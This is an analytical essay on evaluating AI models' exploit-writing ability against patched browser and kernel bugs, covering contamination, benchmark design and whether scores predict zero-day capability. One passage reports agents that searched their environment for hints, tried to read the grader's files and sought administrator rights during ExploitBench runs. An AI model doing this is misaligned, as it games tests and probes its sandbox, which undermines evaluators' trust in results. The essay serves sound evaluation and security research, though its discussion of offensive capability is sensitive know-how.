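A single run per bug looks the same in both cases, but retries now help much less, and nothing can raise the score above 30%. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators need to run each stage repeatedly and let the agent switch to another bug when it makes no progress on the first, as Epoch AI did.

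The weakest stage also limits the full-chain score the most. Making the agent perfect at the first stage would raise its single-pass success rate from 12% to only 15%, while doubling its success rate at the last stage would raise it to 24%. A model can therefore get much better at reading patches and triggering bugs with little change in its full-chain score.

### The failure on Chrome

Ament and colleagues tried similar attacks on Chrome and spent around $100,000 without succeeding. They warn that this isn't strong evidence that Chrome can't be exploited this way, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They name Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, as a candidate.

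One plausible reason for the failure is that Chrome has an extra barrier. By Hacktron's count, a full Chrome chain takes three bugs, because an attacker must escape V8's engine sandbox before the process sandbox, while the simplest Firefox chain takes two. An agent with a 30% chance of getting past the extra barrier would complete 30% as many chains, all else being equal. GLM-5.3's low score on ExploitBench also suggests that the engine sandbox usually stopped it. Google copies security fixes straight into the current version, which leaves fewer of them waiting at any one time and may have contributed too. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and GLM-5.3 may just have failed to find an unpublished bug in Chrome like the one it kept finding in Firefox.

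The spending is also a poor measure of how thoroughly the researchers tested Chrome, because some of it may have gone to preparation. Suppose half of the $100,000 paid for complete attempts at $1,000 each. If those 50 attempts were independent and all failed, a success rate above about 6% would be unlikely. A 5% rate would still be consistent with the failures, though, and at that rate an attacker could expect to spend about $20,000 to get a working Chrome chain.

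## Contamination from public write-ups

After a vendor fixes a serious bug, researchers often publish analyses, give talks and post sample exploits. AI companies train their models on much of the public web, so the training data of a model tested on the bug a year later may include an explanation of how to exploit it. That can raise the model's score without making it more skilled. Evaluators call this contamination, and they use the same word when an agent comes across the answer during the test.

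### Help that a real attacker would also have

During training, a model may have memorised a complete exploit for the test bug, or seen only an analysis that explains the flaw without including an exploit. Even if it knows nothing about this bug, it may have learned general techniques from write-ups of other bugs. During the test, an agent with internet access can look up the answer, and one without it may find a solution in files that the evaluators forgot to remove.

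Whether such help spoils the test depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent.

| Source of help | Attacker on the day of the fix | Attacker facing software a year out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for the same bug | Rarely | Often |
| Analysis of the same bug | Only the patch and the advisory | Often |
| Techniques from write-ups of other bugs | Yes | Yes |
| Web search | Yes, but it finds little about this bug | Yes |
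| Solutions left on the test machine | No | No |

Evaluators who study the patch gap care about the attacker in the middle column. For them, a memorised exploit or analysis distorts the measurement, because neither existed when the patch came out. The same is true if they want to estimate how well a model would exploit a zero-day, which has no write-ups. But general techniques learned from write-ups are a fair part of the model's ability, because human experts learn them from the same sources and anyone who attacks with the model benefits from them.

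Techniques published after a patch can still inflate a model's score on an old bug. Suppose Google fixed a V8 bug in January 2024, and in 2025 somebody published a way out of the engine sandbox that also works on the 2024 version. A model trained in 2026 can combine the bug with the published escape. Someone who read the patch in January 2024 would have had to discover the escape first. The model's score on that bug therefore overstates what it could do with a bug fixed today, because it could not draw on techniques that have yet to be published.

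### Remedies and their weaknesses

Many evaluators pick bugs published after the model's knowledge cutoff, but cutoffs are imprecise and few bugs may qualify. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces KEX-bench, a set of exploit tasks for operating-system kernels. Some AI companies give a cutoff only as a month, so the researchers left bugs from that month out of the comparison. They could not classify bugs as older or newer than Kimi K2.5's cutoff because its maker has not documented one. Only three different bugs counted as newer than any model's cutoff.

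Bugs fixed after the model's release are safer to use, because the model cannot have learned about the fixes in training. Ament and colleagues ran GLM-5.3, released in August, against Firefox versions from mid-September onwards. The next model's training data may cover the same bugs.

Cutting off the internet stops the agent from looking up an exploit, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing in 2024. Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench in containers without a network connection. The agent can still use any exploit its model memorized in training, however, and it can't make the ordinary searches an attacker would. Evaluators can instead give the agent an offline copy of what was public on a particular date, but Ament and colleagues found that expensive to build.

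Removing the regression test makes sense only if an attacker would not have had it. If the vendor publishes the test with the fix, removing it makes the task harder than a real attack, but if the vendor holds it back, as Mozilla now does, leaving it in gives the agent something no attacker had. Lee and Brumley considered removing the tests from ExploitBench but kept each commit as it was.

Evaluators can also choose bugs with no public exploit. They can never be sure that none exists, because one may be in conference slides or on a forum they did not search. Even if there is no public exploit, a detailed analysis of the bug may be public. Choosing these bugs also changes the difficulty of the test. A bug may have no public exploit because it was too hard to exploit or wasn't worth the effort.

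Another approach is to move a known bug into a different program, as the benchmark ZeroDayBench does. A memorised exploit then no longer works, although the model may still recognise the mistake. The bug also has to look natural in the new program, which is hard to achieve in a browser engine or a kernel, where an exploit depends on details of the whole program.

An easier option is to change what the agent has to produce. A KEX-bench task may require the agent to read eight bytes from a memory address that is newly chosen for each run, and ExploitBench uses similar random challenges. Values copied from a public write-up are then useless. But a good public exploit finds the addresses it needs while it runs, so a model that remembers the method could adapt it to the required format and pass.

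#### Reading the transcripts

The evaluators can also read what the agent wrote as it worked. They may find that it recited a known exploit or recognised the bug before looking at the code, but they can't detect recall that it doesn't mention.

ExploitBench's instructions weaken this check. They include the bug's identifier, usually its CVE number, which is a strong cue for recalling it. They also state, "You have NO prior knowledge of any vulnerability", and forbid the model to describe the bug before it has read the patch. A model that remembers the bug may follow these instructions by not mentioning what it remembers, so recall could go undetected in the transcripts.

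Lee and Brumley also run 11 automated checks on every transcript for such things as forbidden file access and fixed memory addresses, but none compares a submission with public exploits. The checks are more useful for catching agents that find answers during the test. In 615 runs, they flagged 19 cases in which agents searched their environment for hints, tried to look into the grading program's files or tried to get administrator rights, and the container blocked every attempt.

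In *ExploitGym*, an AI judge is supposed to reject any exploit that copies a public one. The team measured how well its judges could tell whether an exploit used the intended bug or an unrelated one, but not how well they could spot a copy. Many tasks have no known exploit to copy, which the team gives as a reason to worry less about contamination. That reason applies least to the kernel tasks from Google's KernelCTF, which come with published exploits and detailed explanations.

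Evaluators could also ask each model to describe each bug in a separate session without any files. If the model gives the correct cause, they can report the result for that bug separately. A wrong or empty answer would not prove that the model's training data contained nothing about the bug, because the model might produce that information only when shown the patch.

### Why a fixed set of bugs gets easier

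All 41 ExploitBench bugs were public by May 2026, when the benchmark came out. Training data that extends beyond that month could contain write-ups of any of them, including those missing from earlier models' training data.

Write-ups of the bugs also keep appearing. The security firm Zellic has published a step-by-step account of how to exploit CVE-2025-2135, and Exploit Intel, a security blog, describes an AI-built exploit for CVE-2026-3910. CVE-2024-0519 had no public analysis when Mythos Preview attempted it, but Sidechannels, a researcher's personal site, now has one.

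The benchmark adds to the public material, because Lee and Brumley put its code online along with the transcripts of all the publicly available models they tested. Training a model on those transcripts would expose it to hours of work on the same bugs that are in the test.

A model can also practise on a bug without reading about it. The security company Bugcrowd, where Brumley is chief AI and science officer, sells AI labs training environments in which models learn to exploit real vulnerabilities in open-source software. The company does not list the bugs, so there is no way to tell whether they include any of the 41.

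When a newer model beats an older one on a fixed set of bugs, some of its lead may come from having seen more public write-ups of them. Evaluators can check by running both models on bugs fixed after the newer model's training cutoff. If its lead is about as large there, the progress is real. Lee and Brumley say they can build a new ExploitBench task from a single patch, so adding fresh bugs is easy. But scores from the refreshed set can't be compared with the old ones unless someone reruns the older models, which companies eventually withdraw.

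### Comparing scores on older and newer bugs

The obvious way to measure contamination is to compare a model's results on bugs from before and after its cutoff. Suppose it solves 9 of 15 older bugs and 6 of 15 newer ones, or 60% and 40%. The standard error of the 20-point difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 15 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 15) ≈ 0.18,

so the 95% interval is 20 ± 35 points, from about −15 to +55. The result is compatible with severe contamination, with none, and even with the model doing better on newer bugs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point difference, the evaluators would need nearly 100 bugs in each group. Repeating each bug more often helps only up to a point, because much of the uncertainty comes from which bugs happen to be in the set.

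The study of Linux bugs by Pu and colleagues comes closest to that size. Their stronger model crashed the kernel on 34 of 58 bugs from before its cutoff and 22 of 42 from after it. The difference is about 6 points, with an interval from −14 to +26, which rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. The model also did much worse without the developers' commit messages. A model that remembered the bugs would have depended less on them, so it was probably working most of the bugs out, though all of this evidence concerns only crashes.

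Nobody seems to have published a comparison of similar size for working exploits. KEX-bench has the right design, but its three newer bugs are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

Several results, however, cover only new bugs. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 Windows bugs from after Mythos Preview's cutoff, and the model gained full privileges through 8 of them. GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox that came out after its release. GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 bug first reported in October 2025, which was after its cutoff according to *ExploitGym*, but the defences were turned off.

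Cheng and colleagues tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They used 12 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in real thefts, all reported after every tested model's cutoff. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12. Smart contracts are much smaller than browsers or kernels, but the models had to find the flaws as well as exploit them.

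Models can clearly build exploits for bugs they haven't read about. These results cannot show how much write-ups raise models' scores on older bugs, because none includes a matching set of older bugs.

A clearly higher success rate on older bugs than on newer ones would not prove contamination, because the newer bugs might be harder. A second model with a training cutoff before both groups could serve as a control. If it also does better on the older bugs, the cause is probably the bugs themselves and not the newer model's training data.

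### ExploitBench's older bugs

There are good reasons to suspect contamination in ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley took its bugs from a list, kept by V8's security team, of bugs that people are known to have exploited in contests, reward programmes or real attacks. Some of those people published their work.

Lee and Brumley acknowledge they can't rule out that a model saw a bug, its patch or a write-up in training, and they warn that the scores do not measure "generalization to unseen vulnerabilities". A test on unseen bugs would need private ones, and they refuse to keep zero-days for this purpose. They have not seen a model recite an exploit line by line, and they think the models draw on techniques as a human researcher would.

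Lee and Brumley also write that all 41 bugs were reported in 2024 or later, and Epoch AI gives the same range on its page about the benchmark. This is wrong for at least one bug, CVE-2023-6702, whose number dates it to 2023, though the error matters little by itself. Of the 41 bugs, 19 have CVE numbers from 2023 or 2024, 16 have numbers from 2025 or 2026, and six have no CVE number.

Lee and Brumley publish the results for each bug online, so it is possible to compare Mythos Preview's success on the two dated groups:

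| Mythos Preview | 2023–24 (19 bugs) | 2025–26 (16 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives inside the sandbox, three attempts | 17 (89%) | 13 (81%) |
| Ran own code, three attempts | 11 (58%) | 4 (25%) |
| Ran own code, all six attempts | 14 (74%) | 4 (25%) |

The last row adds the three attempts in which the software sent automatic reminders. Calculated as in the example above, the 95% interval is about 2 to 64 points for the 33-point difference in the second row, which only just excludes zero, and about 20 to 78 points for the 49-point difference in the last row. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain why Mythos Preview did better on the older bugs.

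The first row makes memorised exploits for individual bugs a less convincing explanation for the gap between the two groups, though still a possible one. An agent has to understand the particular bug to build primitives inside the sandbox, so a write-up of that bug should help a great deal at this stage. Yet the two groups differ by only eight points there. Most of the gap appears later, when the agent has to get out of the sandbox and run its own code.

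That later step depends heavily on the version of V8. Older versions lack sandbox fixes that Google made afterwards, and the escapes those fixes closed may since have become public. The agents in *ExploitGym* escaped the sandbox with techniques that were already known. Mythos Preview may therefore have benefited more from weaker defences, and from later knowledge of how to get past them, than from exploits for the test bugs. The types of bug may also differ between the groups. The evidence for this reading is limited, because Mythos Preview built primitives on so many bugs that the first row could hardly show a difference.

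#### A plan that nobody had published

The most-discussed evidence against memorisation is Mythos Preview's exploit for CVE-2023-6702, which used a plan Lee had thought too complex. But a public exploit for this bug already existed. *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*, a talk from KAIST's hacking lab in South Korea, explains how the lab's team exploited the bug for v8CTF, Google's reward programme for V8 exploits.

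Mythos Preview used a different technique from the one in the public exploit. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no information about this technique was publicly available.

If Lee is right, Mythos Preview did not copy its exploit. It may still have drawn on public material that explained the bug and proved that an attacker could use it. With that information, an attacker can skip much of the analysis and concentrate on a better plan. The case is therefore good evidence that the model can build an original exploit, but weak evidence of how it would have done on an unfamiliar bug.

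Bugcrowd's second piece of evidence is CVE-2024-0519, which it says has no public exploit. Attackers used this bug before Google fixed it, but their method never became public. In a case study reposted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026), Lee writes that there was no public report or working proof of concept, and that researchers had tried for a year to reproduce the bug and failed.

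This removes the concern that the model had memorised an analysis, but the model got less far. In its three standard attempts, Mythos Preview reached the patched code but never triggered the bug. With automatic reminders, it triggered the bug and built primitives inside the sandbox, but it never escaped the sandbox, so it did not build a full exploit. It still got further than people had publicly, and did so without a write-up.

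The same caution applies to CVE-2024-7965. Bugcrowd credits Mythos Preview with the first exploit for this bug on x86-64, the processor type in most PCs. According to the per-bug results, the model gained access to memory outside the sandbox but did not run its own code.

Lee and Brumley say that several bugs in the set have no public exploit or bug report. A separate score for those bugs would be more informative than a split by date or a few selected cases. They would have to record what was public at each model's cutoff, because the list of such bugs shrinks as people publish more.

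### Exploits with no public counterpart

After testing GLM-5.3 on hundreds of fixed bugs, Anyday Security searched the US national vulnerability database, the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and public collections of exploits. It found no public exploit for 80% of the bugs for which GLM-5.3 had built a working one.

If the search was thorough, GLM-5.3 cannot have copied most of those exploits. It may still have had access to analyses of the bugs, which such databases and collections can miss. The figure also comes from a vendor whose sales pitch centres on the lack of public exploits. The vendor advertises roughly 200 successes, but some are only crashes, so the 80% does not mean 160 new exploits.

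We also can't tell from the figure whether public exploits helped the model. For that, we would need to know what share of all the bugs it tried had one. If 80% had no public exploit, the same share as among the successes, GLM-5.3 succeeded equally often with and without one. If 95% had none, bugs with a public exploit made up 5% of the attempts but 20% of the successes, so the model's success rate on them was almost five times its rate on the others. Some of that difference could arise because people publish exploits for easier bugs, but contamination would be a serious possibility.

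Anyday could settle the first part by publishing the number of bugs it tried in each group. Its most detailed example, a Linux networking bug, is probably uncontaminated anyway, because Linux developers fixed it in June 2026, about two months before GLM-5.3 came out. That left little time for anyone to publish a write-up and for Z.ai to train on it.

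## What success on patched bugs says about unknown ones

Some evaluators treat a score on patched bugs as a direct measure of how well a model can attack devices that have not been updated. Mythos Preview built exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, so an attacker with the same model and tools could expect to do about as well before users install the patches. This reading is safe as long as the test resembles a real attack, with the usual defences switched on and no help that an attacker would lack.

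Others treat the score as a proxy for zero-day ability, which needs more justification. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues openly relied on this reading in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). When Anthropic announced the model in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, so the company could not describe the model's most impressive zero-day exploits. Instead, it described exploits for two patched Linux bugs and said they were about as sophisticated as the ones it was withholding. Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes of the withheld exploits, which prove that someone had a particular file at a particular time without revealing its contents.

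### The argument for the proxy

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Turning a bug into an exploit is the same work whether or not a fix exists.
2. Evaluators can measure bug-finding separately, or models already find so many bugs that finding them is no longer the obstacle.
3. The two abilities combine, so an attacker with a supply of unknown bugs and a model that can exploit them will get zero-day exploits.

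A rough formula shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a model finds N unknown bugs in a program, a share s of them can be exploited at all, and the model succeeds on a share p of those. The expected number of zero-day exploits is

N × s × p.

A test on patched bugs estimates p if every bug in the set is known to be exploitable. If the set also includes bugs that may not be exploitable, the test estimates s × p.

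### Building the exploit

Once an agent understands a bug, it still has to build primitives, get past the mitigations and run its own code. That work is much the same whether or not the maintainers know about the bug. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Opus 4.6's few successes against Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model made a standard plan while working on one bug and kept it when it switched to another.

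The independent researcher calysteon recognised the method and, in *Observing Claude Opus 4.6 Converge on Browser Exploit Techniques Across Independent Research*, describes Claude using nearly the same steps against a different bug in a different target. This is one person's account of one model, and both exploits went through WebAssembly. It shows that Claude reuses a method, which is necessary for success on patched bugs to predict success on unknown ones, but it doesn't show that the method works on most bugs.

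A patch shows where the bug is and often what causes it. The agents in K-REPRO failed mostly because they misunderstood the bug, which suggests that a test with the patch overstates zero-day ability. The size of the overstatement depends on how the zero-day attacker found the bug. An attacker who found it by reading the code already understands it, perhaps better than someone who has only a terse diff. But if the attacker used a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random inputs until it crashes, they may have only the crash to work from.

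A crash report can understate what a bug lets an attacker do. For one of the patched Linux bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe, the fuzzer reported that the kernel was reading memory it should not. The bug also let an attacker change memory, which is far more useful, but the fuzzer had stopped at the first bad access. *ExploitGym* withholds the patch and supplies a crash and a description, so it is closer to the exploit-writing half of zero-day work than ExploitBench is.

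Agents in most of these tests also have a patched copy of the program, which they can use to check that they are attacking the right bug, but no patched copy exists for a zero-day. Its absence matters little for memory bugs, because a memory-error detector can confirm that an error occurred. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 of the Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported were real.

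In a logic bug, the program runs as written but does not do what its designers wanted, as when a login page lets in someone without a password. Unlike memory bugs, logic bugs don't trigger an alert from any tool. Mythos Preview found many of them in web applications, including ways for an outsider to become an administrator. ExploitBench, *ExploitGym* and the Firefox and Windows tests consist almost entirely of memory bugs and bugs that lead to memory corruption, so they provide little evidence about zero-day work on logic bugs.

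### Finding the bug

Anthropic also first tried to measure bug-finding with old bugs. In late 2025 Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, so the company collected past Firefox vulnerabilities and asked Claude to find them in old versions of the browser. Opus 4.6 found a high percentage of them, but Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that they could not tell how far to trust this result, because some of the bugs may have been in the training data.

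They therefore moved to the current version of Firefox, where any new bug had to be a real discovery. Opus 4.6 reported its first after 20 minutes and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

The same model was poor at exploiting the vulnerabilities it had found. Its two working exploits took several hundred attempts and cost about $4,000. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

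Another of Anthropic's tests shows that the two abilities can diverge. The company regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash from each from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 or 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
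| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many low-tier crashes as the older models, but it reached the top tier on ten fully patched programs and they reached it on none. Counting the bugs found would not have shown most of this difference.

Finding bugs has also become common. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by May 2026. This supports the claim that an attacker with a good model will find plenty of bugs, though not necessarily the ones an exploit needs. A browser chain needs a sandbox escape, which most serious flaws do not provide. Anthropic's unreleased research model found 62 Chrome flaws rated high or critical, of which 13 were sandbox escapes.

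Raw crash counts also overstate how many unknown bugs agents find. While testing agents on CyberGym, Wang and colleagues collected 759 crashes of patched programs. Only 35 of the inputs still crashed the latest versions, and the team sorted these by hand and identified nine distinct zero-days.

The supply of unknown bugs that models can find may also shrink, because vendors now search their own code with the same models that attackers use. The bugs left in a well-defended program will increasingly be ones the models miss, while the bugs in a fixed test set don't get harder. A model's score could therefore hold steady for a year while its chances of finding a usable zero-day in Firefox fell.

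### Combining the two

Most of the trouble with multiplying the two abilities comes from s, the share of found bugs that anyone could exploit. Carlini and colleagues give some detail on several of Mythos Preview's zero-days:

- **OpenBSD.** A 27-year-old bug lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic describes no way to take control with it.
- **FFmpeg.** A 16-year-old bug in the video library corrupts a few bytes of memory. Anthropic thinks an exploit would be difficult.
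- **A virtual machine monitor.** This is software that keeps customers' machines apart on a shared server. The bug lets one customer corrupt the server's memory, but the model could not build a working exploit.
- **FreeBSD.** A 17-year-old bug gives an attacker on the internet complete control of certain file servers, and the model exploited it without help.

Anthropic could discuss only a few of its finds, so the examples are not a random sample. But they show that there can be a large gap between finding serious vulnerabilities and having exploits for them.

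ExploitBench and K-REPRO leave out bugs that can't be exploited, because people had already exploited the bugs in both sets. Across six attempts at each bug, Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 ExploitBench bugs, or 51%, to run its own code. Suppose the model found 50 unknown bugs of the same kind and only a fifth were exploitable. Applying 51% to all 50 would predict about 26 exploits, while the formula gives 50 × 0.2 × 0.51 ≈ 5.

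This objection is weaker against the Firefox test, because Xiao and colleagues chose their 18 patches by component and date, not by whether anyone had exploited the bugs. The 8 successes are therefore a share of ordinary engine fixes, including any for bugs that can't be exploited. Even for ExploitBench, the correction matters less than it might seem, because five zero-day exploits in V8 would be more than enough for an attacker.

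An attacker can find bugs with a cheap model and use a better one to exploit them, or start from crashes that a fuzzer has produced. In Anthropic's work on Firefox 147, Opus 4.6 found the bugs and Mythos Preview later exploited some of them. A model with a high exploit score is therefore useful to a zero-day attacker even if it is bad at finding bugs.

### When the attacker can choose the bug

A test usually assigns the agent a particular bug and lowers its score if it fails to exploit that one. An attacker who has found several zero-day bugs needs a working exploit for only one of them, so the test can understate what the attacker could achieve.

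Suppose a model succeeds on each bug with probability p, and an attacker has five candidate bugs. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview succeeded on 8 of 18 bugs, Opus 4.8 on 2, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 1 each. These rates give:

| Success rate per bug | One candidate | Five candidates | Twenty candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
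| 1 in 18 | 6% | 25% | 68% |
| 2 in 18 | 11% | 45% | 91% |
| 8 in 18 | 44% | 95% | Over 99% |

The best model in the table is eight times as likely as the weakest to succeed on a single bug, but only about one and a half times as likely to succeed on at least one of twenty. Someone with a large supply of bugs may therefore succeed with a model that scores poorly on a test of assigned bugs.

These percentages are imprecise because 18 bugs is a small sample. For 8 successes in 18, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 25% to 66%, so the chance of at least one success among five candidates could be between 76% and over 99%. For 1 success in 18, that chance could be between 5% and 77%.

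Independence is also a strong assumption. Five bugs in the same program share the same defences, and a defence that stops one exploit may stop them all. Suppose half of all programs have a defence the model can never get past, and in the other half it succeeds on eight bugs in nine. Its average success rate is still 8 in 18, but an attacker with five candidate bugs in a single program has about a 50% chance of success instead of 95%, and extra candidates hardly help. Mythos Preview had a similar result on Linux. It found many bugs that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely.

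#### Evidence that choice helps

In a separate test, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 and told it to pick the ones that looked exploitable. It picked 40 and tried to write a privilege escalation exploit for each, using other vulnerabilities as well if necessary. More than half of the attempts worked.

In *ExploitGym*, the same model exploited 12 of 193 assigned Linux bugs with the defences off, and only 3 of those 12 with them on. The choice of bugs can explain only part of the difference between the two tests. The *ExploitGym* agents had a two-hour limit and got no credit for using a different bug, and the two sets of bugs also differ. Contamination probably helped in the other test too, since Carlini and colleagues saw the model sometimes refer to published guides to exploiting the bugs. Still, the same model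 succeeded on about 6% of patched Linux bugs under one set of conditions and over half under another, so predicting zero-day success from such a rate requires knowing which conditions are closer to a real attack.

*ExploitGym* also gives a cleaner comparison because it counts successes through any bug as well as those through the assigned one. Including successes through other bugs raised Mythos Preview's total by 44%, from 157 to 226, and Opus 4.6's by 140%, from 15 to 36. The weaker model gained proportionally more, as in the table above.

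The FreeBSD zero-day shows that an attacker who searches widely can find bugs that are easier to exploit. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours before it found a bug in a place where the usual defences happened not to apply. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting exploit relatively straightforward. Someone choosing bugs for a difficult benchmark might well have left this one out, even though it was ideal for an attacker.

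### Models tested on both kinds of work

If patched bugs are a good proxy for unknown ones, models that do well on one kind should also do well on the other. Published results on both kinds exist for only a few models.

| Model | Patched bugs | Unknown bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15 tasks in *ExploitGym* | Found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities, rarely exploited them |
| Mythos Preview | 157 tasks in *ExploitGym* | Exploits for every major browser and operating system |
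| GLM-5.3 | Close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | Found a way out of Firefox's sandbox, failed on Chrome |
| Anthropic's research model | No published scores | Five attack chains |

#### The Firefox 147 bugs

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tried to exploit the same bugs, which Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. They started from crashes and had no patch, so the task was close to the exploit-writing half of zero-day work. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more attempts.

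The 181 exploits match the 72.4% success rate over 250 attempts in Mythos Preview's system card. Removing the two easiest bugs lowered that rate to 4.4%. The jump from 2 to 181 therefore mostly means that the model could exploit two particular bugs very reliably, not that it could exploit 90 times as many bugs.

Those two bugs are still relevant to estimating zero-day ability. Opus 4.6 could move from one crash to another during an attempt. If Mythos Preview could do the same, it may have succeeded so often partly because it recognised the easy bugs and went for them, which is a skill an attacker would want. The 4.4% is a better guide to how the model would do on a bug it had not chosen.

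Ben Asher and colleagues suspected that Opus 4.6 succeeded partly because the bug was easy to exploit. It did not require carefully arranging the program's memory or using a second flaw to get past other defences. They also gave the model about 350 chances, with hints that pointed it at different parts of the code. Five other Claude models failed the same test, and the researchers did not know why.

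The two models ranked in the same order in the later test on 18 Firefox patches. This agreement supports the proxy less than it appears to, because the two sets of bugs probably overlap, as most of the fixes in both tests shipped in Firefox 148.

#### Mythos Preview's zero-days

Mythos Preview's wider results on unknown bugs are consistent with its high scores on patched ones. Carlini and colleagues report that it found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. On Linux, they report nearly a dozen cases in which it combined two to four vulnerabilities to go from a restricted account to full privileges on the machine.

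In the browser work, the model found the bugs and built the primitives without help, but Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. In one case they extended an exploit into a web page that let the attacker write to the operating system's kernel. That result is not directly comparable with a score from a test without human help.

The Linux failures also show that success on patched bugs predicts success on unknown ones only when the targets and goals are similar. Mythos Preview could use both patched and unknown bugs to go from a restricted account to full control of a Linux machine, but it could not break into one over the network. Someone who knew only that it had exploited more than 20 patched kernel bugs might have predicted that it could do that too.

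#### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a better test because it comes from a different company and scores close to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fasano and colleagues also describe both models as able to build complete exploits on their own.

If success on patched bugs exactly predicted success on unknown ones, GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview should also be about equally good with zero-days. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 found and exploited an unpublished Firefox bug, which Opus 4.6 had not managed, but it failed on Chrome, a browser in which Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities. This may reflect a difference in ability, but it may equally reflect the test conditions. Anthropic had its own researchers, a longer list of targets and an unstated budget, while Ament and colleagues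 required a complete attack that stole a file. Nobody has published results for the two models on the same search for unknown bugs, with the same tools and budget.

#### The five chains of October 2026

Anthropic's research model went further than Mythos Preview had in April. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux Exploits* (2026) sets out what each of its five attacks achieved:

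| Target | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Runs code on the computer, outside the sandbox | The victim opens a web page |
| Safari | Lets a website read data from other sites | The victim opens a web page |
| Android | Copies data from a locked phone | The attacker has the phone |
| Windows | Crashes a server and can keep it down | The server accepts a newer type of web connection |
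| Linux | Runs commands with full privileges | The server has a particular network feature in use |

The Chrome attack combined four flaws. The Linux attack needed no login and no action by a user. Mythos Preview had failed at this kind of attack, but a newer model succeeded within about six months. The Windows attack only stops the server from working, so it would count as a crash in the tests on patched bugs.

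The Hacker News points out that outsiders can check the vendors' fixes and, in some cases, their credits to Anthropic and Claude. Outsiders cannot check how much of the work the model did alone. Anthropic writes that people were little involved but does not say what they did at each step. It has not named the model either, so nobody can match these exploit chains to a score on patched bugs. The chains show that zero-day chains are now possible, but not whether performance on patched bugs would have predicted them.

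The cases support using patched bugs to rank models roughly. The large gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview appears on both patched and unknown bugs. But almost any hard hacking test might have separated those two, and three models are far too few to show how closely the two sets of scores correlate. The cases also give no basis for estimating a model's number of zero-day exploits from its score on patched bugs.

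### A benchmark built on unfamiliar bugs

*ZeroDayBench* comes closer to measuring zero-day work while keeping the advantages of known bugs. It contains 22 serious vulnerabilities that are new to the open-source programs where the agent must find them. The evaluators know each bug is there, so a failure means the agent missed it or could not deal with it.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, and concluded that such models could not yet solve the tasks on their own. That result is out of date, because all three models have successors and Opus 4.6 was finding previously unknown bugs in Firefox by early 2026.

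The agents also had to patch the bugs they found rather than exploit them. Patching can be easier, since a developer can often fix a missing length check in one line without knowing whether an attacker could have used it. But a good patch must also keep the rest of the program working, which an attacker does not care about. The benchmark is therefore mainly useful as evidence about finding bugs. Evaluators could add an exploit task for the same bugs, which would test both finding and exploiting without putting real users at risk.

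### What a high or low score supports

A high score on recent patched bugs, with the defences on, is strong evidence that a model can write exploits for unknown bugs in similar software once those bugs are found. It is also good reason to expect zero-day exploits from anyone who has both the model and a supply of unknown bugs. It does not show that the model can find those bugs itself, and it is little evidence of how the model would perform against targets with different defences.

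A low score is harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 failed to gain full privileges through any of the 21 Windows bugs that Xiao and colleagues gave it, but at 95% confidence its true success rate per bug could still be as high as about 13%. At that rate, an attacker with five independent candidate bugs would have about an even chance of at least one exploit. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, evaluators would need a model to fail on about 290 bugs in a row.

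Even such a long run of failures would be evidence only about the bugs and tools in the test. Ben Asher and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what Opus 4.6 could do, since a better set-up or a skilled user might get more from it. A failure is most informative when the agent had plenty of time and many bugs to choose from but still built no useful primitives. If it built nearly all the parts of an exploit, as Opus 4.8 did, evaluators should expect that a person or a slightly better model could finish it.

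### Risk thresholds

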